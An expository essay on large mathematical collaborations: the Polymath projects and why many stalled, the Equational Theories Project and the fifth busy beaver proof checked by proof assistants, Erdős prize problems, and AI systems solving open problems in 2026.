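Several participants found the work easy to fit around other commitments. Maynard was travelling for much of the second phase but could contribute in short bursts, because there were always several ways to make a small improvement. These constant opportunities also made it hard to stop. Sutherland spent most of a summer on the project and delayed other research. Michel checked for new developments and emailed an idea to other participants while attending a thesis defence.

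Nearly everyone who wrote about the experience mentioned making mistakes in public. Gergely Harcos, a professor in Budapest, posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Sutherland more than once wished he could retract something obviously wrong. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, that his bravery impressed them. Maynard thought it was fortunate that he had not realised how many mathematicians were reading, because he posted half-formed ideas he would otherwise have held back. Some were bad, but he believed others helped the project more at that stage than finished versions would have a few days later.

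For people without permanent posts, credit was the more practical concern. Pace Nielsen did not yet have tenure, and he joined knowing that the time might not count toward it. He was happy for the collective pseudonym to take the credit but also regarded himself as a co-author of the second paper. He saw no clear line between commenting and authorship. Wouter Castryck, a postdoctoral fellow who searched for narrow tuples, felt uneasy about being a "coauthor" of a proof he did not understand in every detail. Maynard knew that hiring committees might give him little credit because they would struggle to judge his share. He accepted this partly because the project was so closely associated with his own earlier result, and he deliberately kept other research going. Most junior contributors would not have such a result.

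Harcos's part in Polymath8, by contrast, attracted far more attention than his other work, although some colleagues had told him not to put much effort into a paper under a pseudonym. These accounts probably lean favourable, because their writers stayed with the project long enough, or followed it closely enough, to want to write about it.

### Crowding out, in 2013 and 2026

When Tao and others proposed the project, the main objection was that such a prominent effort would intimidate other mathematicians out of working on the subject. Supporters replied that Zhang's theorem would attract a surge of interest anyway and that the project's narrow aim left plenty of room for other work. Tao later pointed to the papers that followed. In the months after Zhang's result, six preprints extended it in other directions, and two more, by Pintz and by Maynard, beat the project's record for the bound.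 Another eleven papers followed Maynard's breakthrough.

This is good evidence that research in the area continued, but a list of papers cannot include work that people decided not to start. Maynard's testimony partly supports the objectors. He had planned to avoid nearby problems because of the project, and the most important result of the period came about because he did not fully stick to that plan.

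In *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, the Chinese technology writer 梦晨 (2026) reports that Tao remembers the rush to improve Zhang's number pushing authors to cut corners on explanation and checking. Tao recalls proposing Polymath8 to turn the race into a collaboration.

Competition to lower the bound resumed in 2026. According to 梦晨, Stadlmann had worked on her improvement for two years without AI and was still strengthening it when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem, so on 31 August she released what she had. Within four days, Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186. On 4 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi, reached 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026). In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Weijie Su, who led OpenAI's attempt, said that the 186 result made fuller use of an existing framework and so was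 not a major mathematical breakthrough.

Polymath8 did much the same kind of work over many months, and AI systems now do it in days or weeks. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort before the original project has time to develop, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions in response. In 2009, Gowers's remedy for the fear of theft was a public, dated comment. Such a comment still shows who had an idea first, but it no longer gives that person much time to develop it.

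## Polymath projects that stalled, and the people who finished them

Polymath1 and Polymath8 belong to a series of sixteen numbered projects. The combinatorialist Gil Kalai ran two of the others, and he reports what became of both in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The table lists goals and dates from the Polymath wiki, along with later developments. Each year is when the project launched, or when it was proposed if the wiki has no launch date.

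| No. | Year | Goal | Outcome | Paper from the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2009 | Elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem | Success | 2012 |
| 2 | 2009 | Show that "explicitly defined" Banach spaces contain a classical sequence space | Stalled | None |
| 3 | 2010 | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Stalled; OpenAI disproved it in 2026 | None |
| 4 | 2009 | Find large primes quickly without randomness | Partial result | 2012 |
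| 5 | 2010 | Erdős discrepancy problem | Stalled; Tao solved it in 2015 | None |
| 6 | 2011 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem | Stalled; others improved them later | None |
| 7 | 2012 | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | Stalled; Judge and Mondal proved it in 2020 | None |
| 8 | 2013 | Smaller bound on gaps between primes | From 70,000,000 to 246 | Two, 2014 |
| 9 | 2013 | Complexity bounds from ideas behind Borel determinacy | Stalled | None |
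| 10 | 2015 | Better bounds for sunflowers | Stalled; OpenAI proved the full conjecture in 2026 | None |
| 11 | 2016 | Frankl's union-closed conjecture | Stalled; still open in October 2026 | None |
| 12 | 2017 | Rota's basis conjecture | Stalled after a small partial result | None |
| 13 | 2017 | Intransitive dice | Proof of the main conjecture in one model | Preprint, 2022 |
| 14 | 2017 | Classify homogeneous norms on groups | Success in five days | 2018 |
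| 15 | 2018 | Smaller upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | From 0.5 to 0.22 | 2019 |
| 16 | 2018 | Simpler proof that colouring the plane takes at least five colours | Much smaller examples | Several, under participants' own names |

On a generous count, six projects reached a main goal (1, 8, 13, 14, 15 and 16), Polymath4 got part of the way and nine stalled. Some of the successes were modest. Polymath14 was unplanned and began when Terence Tao discussed a question from Apoorva Khare on his blog and readers answered it. Polymath15 worked on a constant that is at most 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. As Kalai explained when the project began, Brad Rodgers and Tao had already proved that the constant is at least 0, and nobody expected the project to lower the upper bound all the way to 0. The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November 2026 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying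 the mathocalypse*), so the constant is exactly 0.

### Polymath5 and the Erdős discrepancy problem

After Polymath1, Timothy Gowers listed nine possible projects, and readers chose the Erdős discrepancy problem in a series of polls. The problem concerns an endless list of plus and minus signs. For any step d, one can read only the signs in places d, 2d, 3d and so on, and keep a running total, adding 1 for each plus and subtracting 1 for each minus. Paul Erdős asked whether any list keeps all these totals within a fixed bound, whatever the step, and he expected that none does.

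Pencil and paper are enough when the bound is 1. Every total after an even number of signs must then be 0, so along any step the first two signs are opposite, the next two are opposite, and so on. If the list starts with a plus, this forces the first ten signs:

\+ − − + − + + − − +

Place 12 must be a minus, because reading every second sign pairs it with place 10. But it must also be a plus, because reading every third sign pairs it with place 9, so no list of twelve signs works.

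Even a bound of 2 is far harder to settle. Polymath5's participants used a computer to find a list of 1,124 signs that stays within this bound. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a program for solving logical constraints to find a list of 1,160 signs and prove that 1,161 is impossible. This settled one more bound but did not suggest how to settle them all.

The problem is hard partly because some lists come very close to being counterexamples. In one such list, the sign for each number depends on what is left after dividing out every factor of 3. The sign is plus if that result leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and minus if it leaves remainder 2. The running total doesn't reach 10 until place 29,524. Any proof has to rule out lists whose totals grow even more slowly.

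That list is completely multiplicative, meaning that the sign at place mn is the product of the signs at places m and n. Reading it with step d therefore gives the original list again, possibly with every sign reversed, so the size of the totals doesn't depend on the step. Participants in Polymath5 used Fourier analysis to show that if a list with bounded totals existed, there would also be a random completely multiplicative function whose totals were bounded on average. Its values would be points on the unit circle in the complex plane rather than only +1 and −1. They could therefore study highly structured functions with a single step instead of arbitrary lists with all possible steps. They also had an argument that near misses like the one above must eventually fail, but they could not show that a function with bounded totals had to resemble a near miss.

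Tao supplied this in September 2015. If a function's running totals are bounded, its total over any short stretch is also small. Squaring that short total gives one positive term for each place, plus products of values at different places. The products have to cancel the positive terms, so values at nearby places must be correlated. Earlier in 2015, Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł had proved a theorem about how multiplicative functions behave over short stretches. Tao built on it to prove that such correlation occurs only when the function resembles a repeating pattern, apart from a slow rotation around the circle. He then completed the proof by extending Polymath5's argument about near misses.

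Tao's proof uses three ingredients, and he credits two of them, the reduction and the final argument, to Polymath5. He also thanks Uwe Stroinski, who suggested in a comment on Tao's blog that recent work on multiplicative functions might be related to the Erdős discrepancy problem.

### Polymath11 and Frankl's union-closed conjecture

In 1979, Péter Frankl conjectured that if a finite family of sets contains the union of any two of its members, and at least one member is nonempty, then some element belongs to at least half of the sets. For example, in the family {a}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, the element a belongs to three of the four sets. The conjecture would be false for any fraction larger than half, because in the family of all subsets of a finite set, each element belongs to exactly half of the subsets.

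Gowers launched Polymath11 in January 2016. He and his readers spent much of their effort on stronger versions of the conjecture, since a stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove, and on families that might refute them. According to the wiki, the project ended in January 2017. By then, nobody had proved that every family has an element in even a millionth of its sets. The best general result was that a family of N sets has an element in at least roughly 1/log₂ N of them, a share that shrinks towards zero as N grows.

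Justin Gilmer, a machine-learning researcher at Google who had left academic mathematics, proved in November 2022 that some element always belongs to at least 1% of the sets. His short argument uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A random choice among N equally likely sets has entropy log₂ N, the highest possible for any way of choosing among those sets.

Gilmer picked two sets from the family, independently and at random. Their union is also in the family, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ N. An element that belongs to each random set with probability p belongs to the union with probability 2p − p². If the element is rare, this probability is closer to an even chance, so the element's presence is harder to predict. For p = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.19 and the entropy for that element rises from 0.47 bits to 0.70. The elements may depend on one another, but Gilmer showed that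 enough of this gain remains when they are revealed one at a time. If every element belonged to fewer than 1% of the sets, the union's entropy would exceed log₂ N, which is impossible.

Within the same month, Ryan Alweiss, Brice Huang and Mark Sellke pushed the method much further, as did Zachary Chase and Shachar Lovett, Will Sawin, and Luke Pebody. For a single element, the gain disappears when 2p − p² equals 1 − p, because an event with probability q is as hard to predict as one with probability 1 − q. This happens at p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. In 2023, Jingbo Liu reached 38.2709% by choosing the two sets less independently.

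Progress since then has been slow, and the bound is still short of the 50% that the full conjecture requires. *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2026) tries to improve on Liu's figure, using ChatGPT to help with exploratory calculations and proof checking. *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* (2026) continues the same line of work. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) formalized the proof of a special case in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*.

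### Smaller gains and later solutions

Participants in Polymath4 looked for a fast method of finding a prime larger than a given number N. Testing random numbers works well in practice, but no one can guarantee how long it will take. The best method without randomness takes about √N steps, and the participants did not beat it. They did find a faster way to tell whether an interval contains an odd or even number of primes. If the number is odd, the interval must contain a prime, but if it is even, the interval may contain none.

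Polymath7 worked on the hot spots conjecture, which says that as heat spreads through an unevenly heated, insulated metal plate, the hottest point moves to the edge. Participants tried to prove it for plates shaped like acute triangles but did not finish. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* reports that some of their ideas were used, with permission, in a separate publication. In that publication, Bartłomiej Siudeja proved the conjecture for acute triangles with an angle of at most 30 degrees. Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal later proved it for all triangles.

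Timothy Chow proposed Rota's basis conjecture for Polymath12. A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n vectors that generate the whole space without redundancy. Gian-Carlo Rota conjectured in 1989 that if n bases form the rows of an n-by-n grid, one can always reorder the vectors within each row so that every column is a basis too. In a harder "online" version, the rows arrive one at a time and nobody may rearrange earlier ones. This version is false for matroids, which generalise sets of vectors, so participants asked how many columns one can still make into bases. According to a stocktaking post on the polymath blog, the answer lies between about n/3 and n/2. The organiser thought closing the gap would make a short paper.

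In 2018 Matija Bucić, Matthew Kwan, Alexey Pokrovskiy and Benny Sudakov proved that about half the columns are always achievable in Rota's original problem, up from a previous guarantee on the order of n/log n. In 2020 Pokrovskiy proved that all but a vanishing fraction of the columns are achievable. Neither Rota's conjecture nor Frankl's appears in *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from OpenAI's October results that includes 37 groups of papers in combinatorics. It does include a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. This is stronger than the result Polymath16 was trying to simplify.

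Kalai's own two problems were solved a few weeks later. Polymath3 asked how many edges may be needed to get from one corner of a high-dimensional polyhedron to another. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Warren Hirsch's original guess was n − d for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010 with an example only about 5% over the limit, which left open whether some polynomial in n and d could bound this number. OpenAI's counterexample shows that no polynomial can. Polymath10 was about sunflowers, collections of sets in which every pair has exactly the same elements in common. Erdős and Richard Rado had conjectured that a family of k-element sets must contain a sunflower of a given size once it has more than Cᵏ members, for some constant C, and this turned out to be true.

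### Why the projects stalled

Polymath8's participants write in their retrospective that projects stalled because promising ideas ran into obstacles that seemed insurmountable and because attention fell below a critical mass. These reasons are hard to separate, since people tend to leave a discussion that has stopped making progress. Polymath5, at least, did not fail for lack of attention, because Gargiulo and colleagues counted more posts there than in Polymath1.

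The obstacle explains Polymath5 much better. The participants stopped more than two years before Matomäki and Radziwiłł proved the theorem they needed, and it is hard to see how more comments would have produced it. But the obstacle does not explain Frankl's conjecture. Entropy had been a standard tool for decades, and Gilmer's proof would have been just as valid in 2016. Gowers argued for large groups partly because they are more likely to have a lucky idea. Here, one person outside academia turned an available idea into a proof after a year of public discussion among people who knew the subject had failed to do so. This is only one case, but it counts against his argument.

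Polymath11, on Frankl's conjecture, also had no constant for participants to improve in small steps, as they could with the bound in Polymath8. Once Gilmer found one, several groups improved it within days of each other. If Gowers had started the project in December 2022, it might have looked much like Polymath8. But a number alone isn't enough. Polymath4, Polymath6 and Polymath10 all had one, and participants couldn't improve it. Zhang's proof gave Polymath8 both a number and a new method that left plenty of room for improvement.

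Of the projects that stalled, Polymath12 is the one that most plausibly did so for lack of time. The organiser wrote that momentum had dropped, perhaps because he and the other main participants had become busy with other priorities. He did not think they were stuck, and he listed several leads that few people had pursued. The much stronger theorem of 2018 partly supports his view, since it shows that substantial progress was within reach, though not necessarily along any of his leads.

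The choice of problem probably also mattered. Polymath1 started from a theorem that had already been proved, whereas several later projects took on famous conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades. Polymath3's participants didn't know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

### What a stalled project leaves behind

Defenders of the format reply that even a stalled project leaves its ideas in public, where anyone can use them. Polymath5 is strong evidence that such ideas can be valuable, since its ideas make up two of the three parts of Tao's proof. It is weaker evidence for the value of the public record, because Tao had taken part in Polymath5 and might have gained the same ideas from a private collaboration. Stroinski's comment shows the value of openness more clearly, because it came from a reader who could follow both the old project and the new research.

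Ideally, a stranger would find an old thread and use it to solve the problem. *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (2026) comes fairly close. It refutes a conjecture related to Frankl's and refers readers to comments on Gowers's blog from three days in February 2016, where participants had discussed the conditions on the weights. So blog comments can still be useful after ten years. Gilmer's argument, however, did not depend on any of Polymath11's partial results. A public record helps most when someone's new idea happens to fit the old reduction, which hosts can't arrange in advance.

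### Why the format became rarer

Five of the sixteen projects began between February 2017 and April 2018, and then the numbering stopped. The last four all reached a main goal on the generous count above, so a run of failures did not end the series. In 2019 Tao started what Kalai called "a sort of polymath" on whether a polynomial can match pairs of rational numbers one to one with single rational numbers, and in 2021 Kalai prepared a new list of proposals.

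Gowers, Tao and Kalai hosted most of the projects, so the number of projects depended heavily on their time. Tao has since argued that such collaborations are hard to enlarge because people have to check and organise every contribution by hand. A shortage of time fits the history better than a loss of faith in the idea, although the hosts may have become interested in other things.

Gowers and Kalai returned to the format in 2026. Gowers proposed a project about Artin–Tits groups with some AI component, and in April Kalai announced that he, Nissan Hajaj and Ido Kaminer planned to run projects combining Polymath with AI. Kalai's list of candidates included his two old problems, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the sunflower conjecture. OpenAI released its solutions to both on 24 November.

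## Crowdsourced proofs checked by computer: equational theories and the fifth busy beaver number

In the Polymath projects, people had to check everything, from single comments to the finished paper. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues point out in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that ordinary collaborations depend on the same kind of checking. A few people who share a background discuss a problem, write up their parts, read one another's work and send it to a journal. This doesn't work with fifty people who have never met, because nobody knows how careful the others are or has time to read everything they write.

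A proof assistant removes much of this burden, because organisers can accept a stranger's proof without following the argument. Two projects have used proof assistants to organise large groups of volunteers. The Equational Theories Project required computer-checked proofs from the start. The Busy Beaver Challenge had been running for two years when a volunteer surprised the others with a computer-checked proof.

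### Twenty-two million small questions

A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The integers with subtraction are one example. An equational law is an equation that must hold whichever elements the letters stand for, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

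Some implications take one line to prove. Suppose a magma satisfies x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z. Then x ◇ y and y ◇ x both equal x ◇ x, so the operation is commutative.

A single magma is enough to refute an implication. This table defines an operation on 0 and 1:

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1. So the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

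Terence Tao launched the project in September 2024 to answer the same question for every pair of laws that use ◇ at most four times. There are 4,694 such laws, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications. A moderator who spent one minute on each would need about 42 years without a break.

Any true implication has a finite proof that rewrites one side of the implied equation into the other, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a proof exists. Proofs can be hard to find even for short laws. The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) forces all elements to be equal, but people have found proofs of this only with a computer's help.

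Most of the 22 million questions were much easier. Participants searched all the magmas with two to four elements, about 4.3 billion tables, and found 524 that together refute 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. To prove the true implications, they used automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by combining and rewriting equations.

Many answers also follow from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Swapping the two sides of every ◇ in both laws does not change whether one implies the other. Participants therefore had to formalize only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations. Programs outside Lean derive the rest, so the complete result depends on a small amount of bookkeeping that Lean has not checked.

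The participants finished on 14 April 2025, after about seven months. About 37% of the implications are true. Nearly a third of the laws (1,496) force all elements to be equal.

### How fifty strangers divided the work

More than fifty people contributed. They talked on an existing chat forum for Lean users and kept their proofs on GitHub, a site for storing code and proposing changes to it. Organisers posted tasks on GitHub, and volunteers claimed them by commenting. A script made sure that only one person held a task at a time, and anyone who got stuck could give the task back. When a volunteer submitted a proof, other scripts ran it through Lean and two further checking programs. An organiser then reviewed the proof and added it to the shared collection.

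Gowers asked Polymath1's participants to announce long calculations before starting them. Claiming a task on GitHub served the same purpose, without anyone having to remember who was doing what. In an earlier Lean project, Tao had recorded claims by hand, which took a lot of time. The team formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated method.

A chat exchange between Nielsen and Tao (2024) shows how this worked day to day. Pace Nielsen, who had also taken part in Polymath8, reported that his approach to one law could not succeed and gave up his claim to it. In the same message, he posted a written proof about a different law. Tao replied five minutes later that he would turn a GitHub entry into a formalization task. This let Nielsen contribute a proof without writing any Lean, and the project recorded results like his as conjectures until someone formalized them.

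This precaution was necessary because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors. Petracci, a contributor who wrote his master's thesis on the project, describes one refutation that built an infinite magma step by step. The written proof looked complete, and its mistakes were found only during formalization.

Because Lean checked the proofs, the project could handle far more of them than a Polymath host could read, but it still needed organisers who understood both the mathematics and the software. Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers to the lead scientist and senior researchers in a large laboratory. They reviewed definitions, helped people who were stuck, and banned Lean commands that rely on more than its small trusted core. They also maintained the surrounding scripts, where one indexing error could have led volunteers to work on many false conjectures. The initial team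 was too small for all this. Participants developed a theory of free magmas, for example, before noticing that the basic construction was already in Lean's standard library.

### The hardest refutation and the question left open

Perhaps two dozen refutations needed a construction of their own. The hardest was to show that

x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)

does not imply

x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)).

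This took several months, and the Lean proof, by multiple contributors, is just over 4,000 lines long.

Some refutations are difficult because no finite table can provide them. For example, consider the law

x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z).

It holds for the integers if x ◇ y means 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down. But the equation

x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x

fails there, because at x = 1 the right side is 0.

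In a finite magma, the law does imply this equation. Read from the inside out, the law combines x with z on the right, combines the result with y on the left, repeats both steps, and returns x. Combining with y on the left can therefore produce every element, and combining with z on the right never gives the same result for two different elements. On a finite set, a step with either property can be undone, so the cycle can also start with y on the left. Setting x, y and z equal then gives the equation.

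Participants therefore also answered all 22 million questions for finite magmas alone, except for one implication and its mirror image. They could not determine whether every finite magma satisfying

x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))

also satisfies

x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

The implication is false for infinite magmas, and Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that it is false for finite ones too.

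Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, a chat thread about this question, showed that a finite counterexample needs an element x such that y ◇ x never equals x for any y. This rules out the many candidates in which different choices of y always give different results, because y ◇ x would then take every value in the finite set, including x. According to *Equation 677*, the Equational Theories project's chapter on the problem, no formula of the form ax + by + c can give a counterexample either. Participants have built several finite magmas in which different choices of y sometimes give the same result, including some with between 55 and 176 elements in early 2026, but none is a counterexample.

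Nobody in the thread had settled the question by the end of February 2026, and the project's chapter still gave only partial results in June. By then the work resembled ordinary research. A handful of people exchanged long technical messages about how to glue small magmas into larger ones, and outsiders could no longer judge how close they were by watching the number of open cases fall.

### What helped, and what the organisers planned

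Bolan and colleagues list eight factors that seemed to help. They chose the problem because it suited both crowds and computers, so several of these factors were in place before volunteers joined.

| Factor | What it meant here | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal and progress measure | A count of implications still open | Choice of problem |
| Modularity | People could work on a few implications with one technique | Choice of problem |
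| Few prerequisites | General familiarity with algebra, no Lean expertise | Choice of problem |
| Wide range of difficulty | Ideas that failed on hard cases often settled easier ones | Choice of problem |
| Usable existing software | Automated provers needed little adaptation | Choice of problem |
| Central platforms | One chat channel, one collection of proofs, one proof language | Set up in the early stages |
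| Visual tools | Web pages for exploring open cases and testing tables | Built during the project |
| Openness to new methods | A later volunteer introduced a useful theory new to the others | Organisers left the methods open |

The list comes from participants in a single successful project, so we can't tell from it which factors were essential. Comparing that project with the stalled Polymath projects helps a little, because some of them also had a measure of progress. In the Equational Theories Project, however, the number of open cases could fall quickly while the hardest ones remained untouched. This range of difficulty was probably as important as the progress measure, because it gave newcomers something useful to do on their first day.

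Speed also had a drawback. Bolan and colleagues suspect that by running automated provers early, they missed some more interesting, human-readable proofs. For one law, participants developed a sophisticated theory before anyone found the finite tables that made it unnecessary, and nobody would have developed it if the tables had come first. The finished catalogue did reveal some unfamiliar structures, including a family of magmas whose finite members always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, though nobody in the project could prove this.

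### The fifth busy beaver number

The Busy Beaver Challenge finished its proof a few months before Tao's project began. The proof is about Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. Each machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol it reads, a table lists what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. If the entry is blank, the machine stops.

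The fifth busy beaver number, BB(5), is the largest number of steps that a five-state machine can take before stopping when it starts on a tape full of zeros. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the record requires showing that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. No single algorithm can do this for machines of every size, because it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state one.

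Earlier attempts had been hard to trust. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that left only 43 machines undecided, but its code, about 6,000 lines, was undocumented. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have excluded 900 machines by hand, leaving only 100, but Blanchard and colleagues could find neither his code nor the 900 proofs.

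Tristan Stérin created a website in 2022 where people could work on the problem together. Their first task was to list the machines. A five-state machine has ten table entries, each of which is either blank or one of 20 instructions, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. Most are redundant, so the participants started with an empty table and filled in an entry only when the machine reached it, making a separate copy for each possible instruction. They also treated machines that differ only in the names of their states as one machine. This left 181,385,789 machines.

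Volunteers then wrote deciders, programs that try to work out whether a given machine stops. A decider returns "stops", "never stops" or "unknown". Machines that stop were easy to identify, because a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly. To show that a machine never stops, most deciders search for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops.

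For example, one machine might move right and stay in its starting state whenever it reads a 0 in that state. At every step, it is in the starting state with only zeros ahead. The next step leads to another situation of the same kind, so the machine runs forever. For more complicated machines, the set may include situations that never occur, but the proof still works as long as the machine would not stop in any of them.

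Each machine went through a series of deciders until one determined whether it halts. The deciders left only 13 machines unresolved, and volunteers proved individually that each runs forever. One settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

### From shared programs to a single proof

Most contributors had no academic post. They were mainly students or people in software jobs, mostly under 30, and some stayed anonymous. About 400 people exchanged 135,000 messages on the project's chat server, and contributors published more than 20 collections of deciders in many programming languages. The website showed how many machines were still undecided, which encouraged people to keep going.

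At first the participants checked results by hand. They accepted a decider only after someone else had independently reproduced it with the same results and there was a written proof that it was correct. When the project began, using a proof assistant was only a hope. A few volunteers started verifying individual deciders in one anyway, but most participants thought that checking all 181 million machines this way would take too much computing power.

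In spring 2024 a contributor who goes by mxdys released a Coq proof that did this. It included almost all of the group's work from the previous two years, along with new methods that made the argument much simpler. To check the result, someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. The proof first took about 13 hours to run on a laptop, and later versions take about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

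The busy beaver proof is better evidence for openness than Polymath1. Stérin did not know in advance that he needed mxdys, whereas Gowers already knew everyone in Polymath1's final group. The proof also reused programs and arguments that many people had written. A determined individual might have finished eventually, since Georgiev got down to 43 undecided machines on his own. But without either a proof assistant or many independent checkers, others would have had little reason to believe the result.

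However, the project was not easy to join. Many newcomers felt overwhelmed by the disorder, and some members had to act as "research maintainers" who kept track of what the group knew. A proof assistant can check a finished proof, but it doesn't help newcomers decide which of 135,000 messages to read.

This approach runs into difficulty with the six-state problem. By September 2025, participants had reduced about 33 billion machines to roughly 1,214 undecided ones. One of these, called Antihydra, depends on a sequence that starts with 8, in which each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. The machine runs forever exactly when the sequence never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously hard problem about a similar rule. Volunteers can work on the other machines in parallel, but nobody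 will know BB(6) until someone also solves Antihydra.

### Language models, then and later

The language models publicly available in 2024 and early 2025 did not write many of the proofs in the Equational Theories Project, although some participants had at first hoped they would. They were useful for writing web pages and completing lines of Lean code. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that, once verified, settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, though, the models suggested nothing useful that the participants could not already propose. Automated provers, a much older technology, were far more effective.

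Participants also trained a small neural network on 60% of the answers, and its predictions were 99.7% accurate. At that rate, about 66,000 answers across the whole set would still be wrong, and the predictions come without proofs.

In 2026, the SAIR Foundation turned the project's data into a competition, the Mathematics Distillation Challenge. In its first stage, entrants only had to label each implication true or false. Someone who always answered "false" would be right about 63% of the time on the full set. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models on this task, therefore mainly used 400 problems with nearly equal numbers of true and false answers.

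The second stage required a Lean-checked proof or counterexample for every answer. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a solver that tries small tables and short proofs before longer searches. It solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation but came sixth overall. In further tests, it had limited success with counterexamples that require infinite magmas. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) describes another entry, which puts its algebraic methods and search rules in a single source file. These programs can now do in one run the work that volunteers once divided into tasks. But their designers could learn from the project's methods and answers, so the results do not show that the volunteers were unnecessary.

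By 2026, language models were also doing more of the mathematical work in a neighbouring area, the study of semigroups, which are magmas that satisfy the associative law. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, covers all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements. For each one, it gives either a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow or a proof that no such list exists, which is the case for four of them. Language-model agents proposed the lists, searched for counterexamples and wrote the proofs, and Lean checked the results. The human researchers chose the targets, approved changes and restarted agents that had stalled, using about 1,100 prompts over three months.

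## The Erdős problems: cash offers, a public list and AI solvers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed the discrepancy problem that Polymath5 did not solve, along with thousands of others. He shared them in papers and letters, often offering cash for the first solution. More than a thousand are now listed on a public website, and in 2026 AI systems began solving them in large numbers.

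### What the prize money did

Erdős's rewards ranged from $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the amount reflected his view of a problem's importance or difficulty. Erdős joked that his harder problems paid less per hour than the minimum wage. He offered $500 for the discrepancy problem, and Endre Szemerédi earned $1,000 for his theorem. Erdős also offered $10,000 for a question about unusually large gaps between primes, which two groups answered independently in 2014.

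The offers Erdős paid would be hard to count reliably, because he made them in letters and conversation as well as in print. Many winners framed their cheques instead of cashing them, because they valued the signature more than the money. After Erdős died, his friend Ronald Graham let winners choose between a real cheque and one that Erdős had signed in advance, which no bank would honour. A foundation in Iowa has promised to pay the remaining bounties.

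The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes are larger and more formal. In 2000 the institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems that, according to *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), mathematicians thought should get more attention. Grigori Perelman was already working towards one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. He posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. In 2010 he turned the money down, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, deserved as much credit. The institute awarded no other Millennium Prize in the first 25 years.

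People do not seem to have done the work for the money in either case, but the money did draw their attention to particular problems. Companies later found a famous list of hard problems very useful for showing what their AI models could do.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found something similar in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), a study of a century of competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Prizes drew many more competitors and seem to have raised the quality of patents, but medals mattered more than cash. The comparison with mathematics is loose because a medal helps to sell products such as ploughs, and mathematicians don't sell their theorems.

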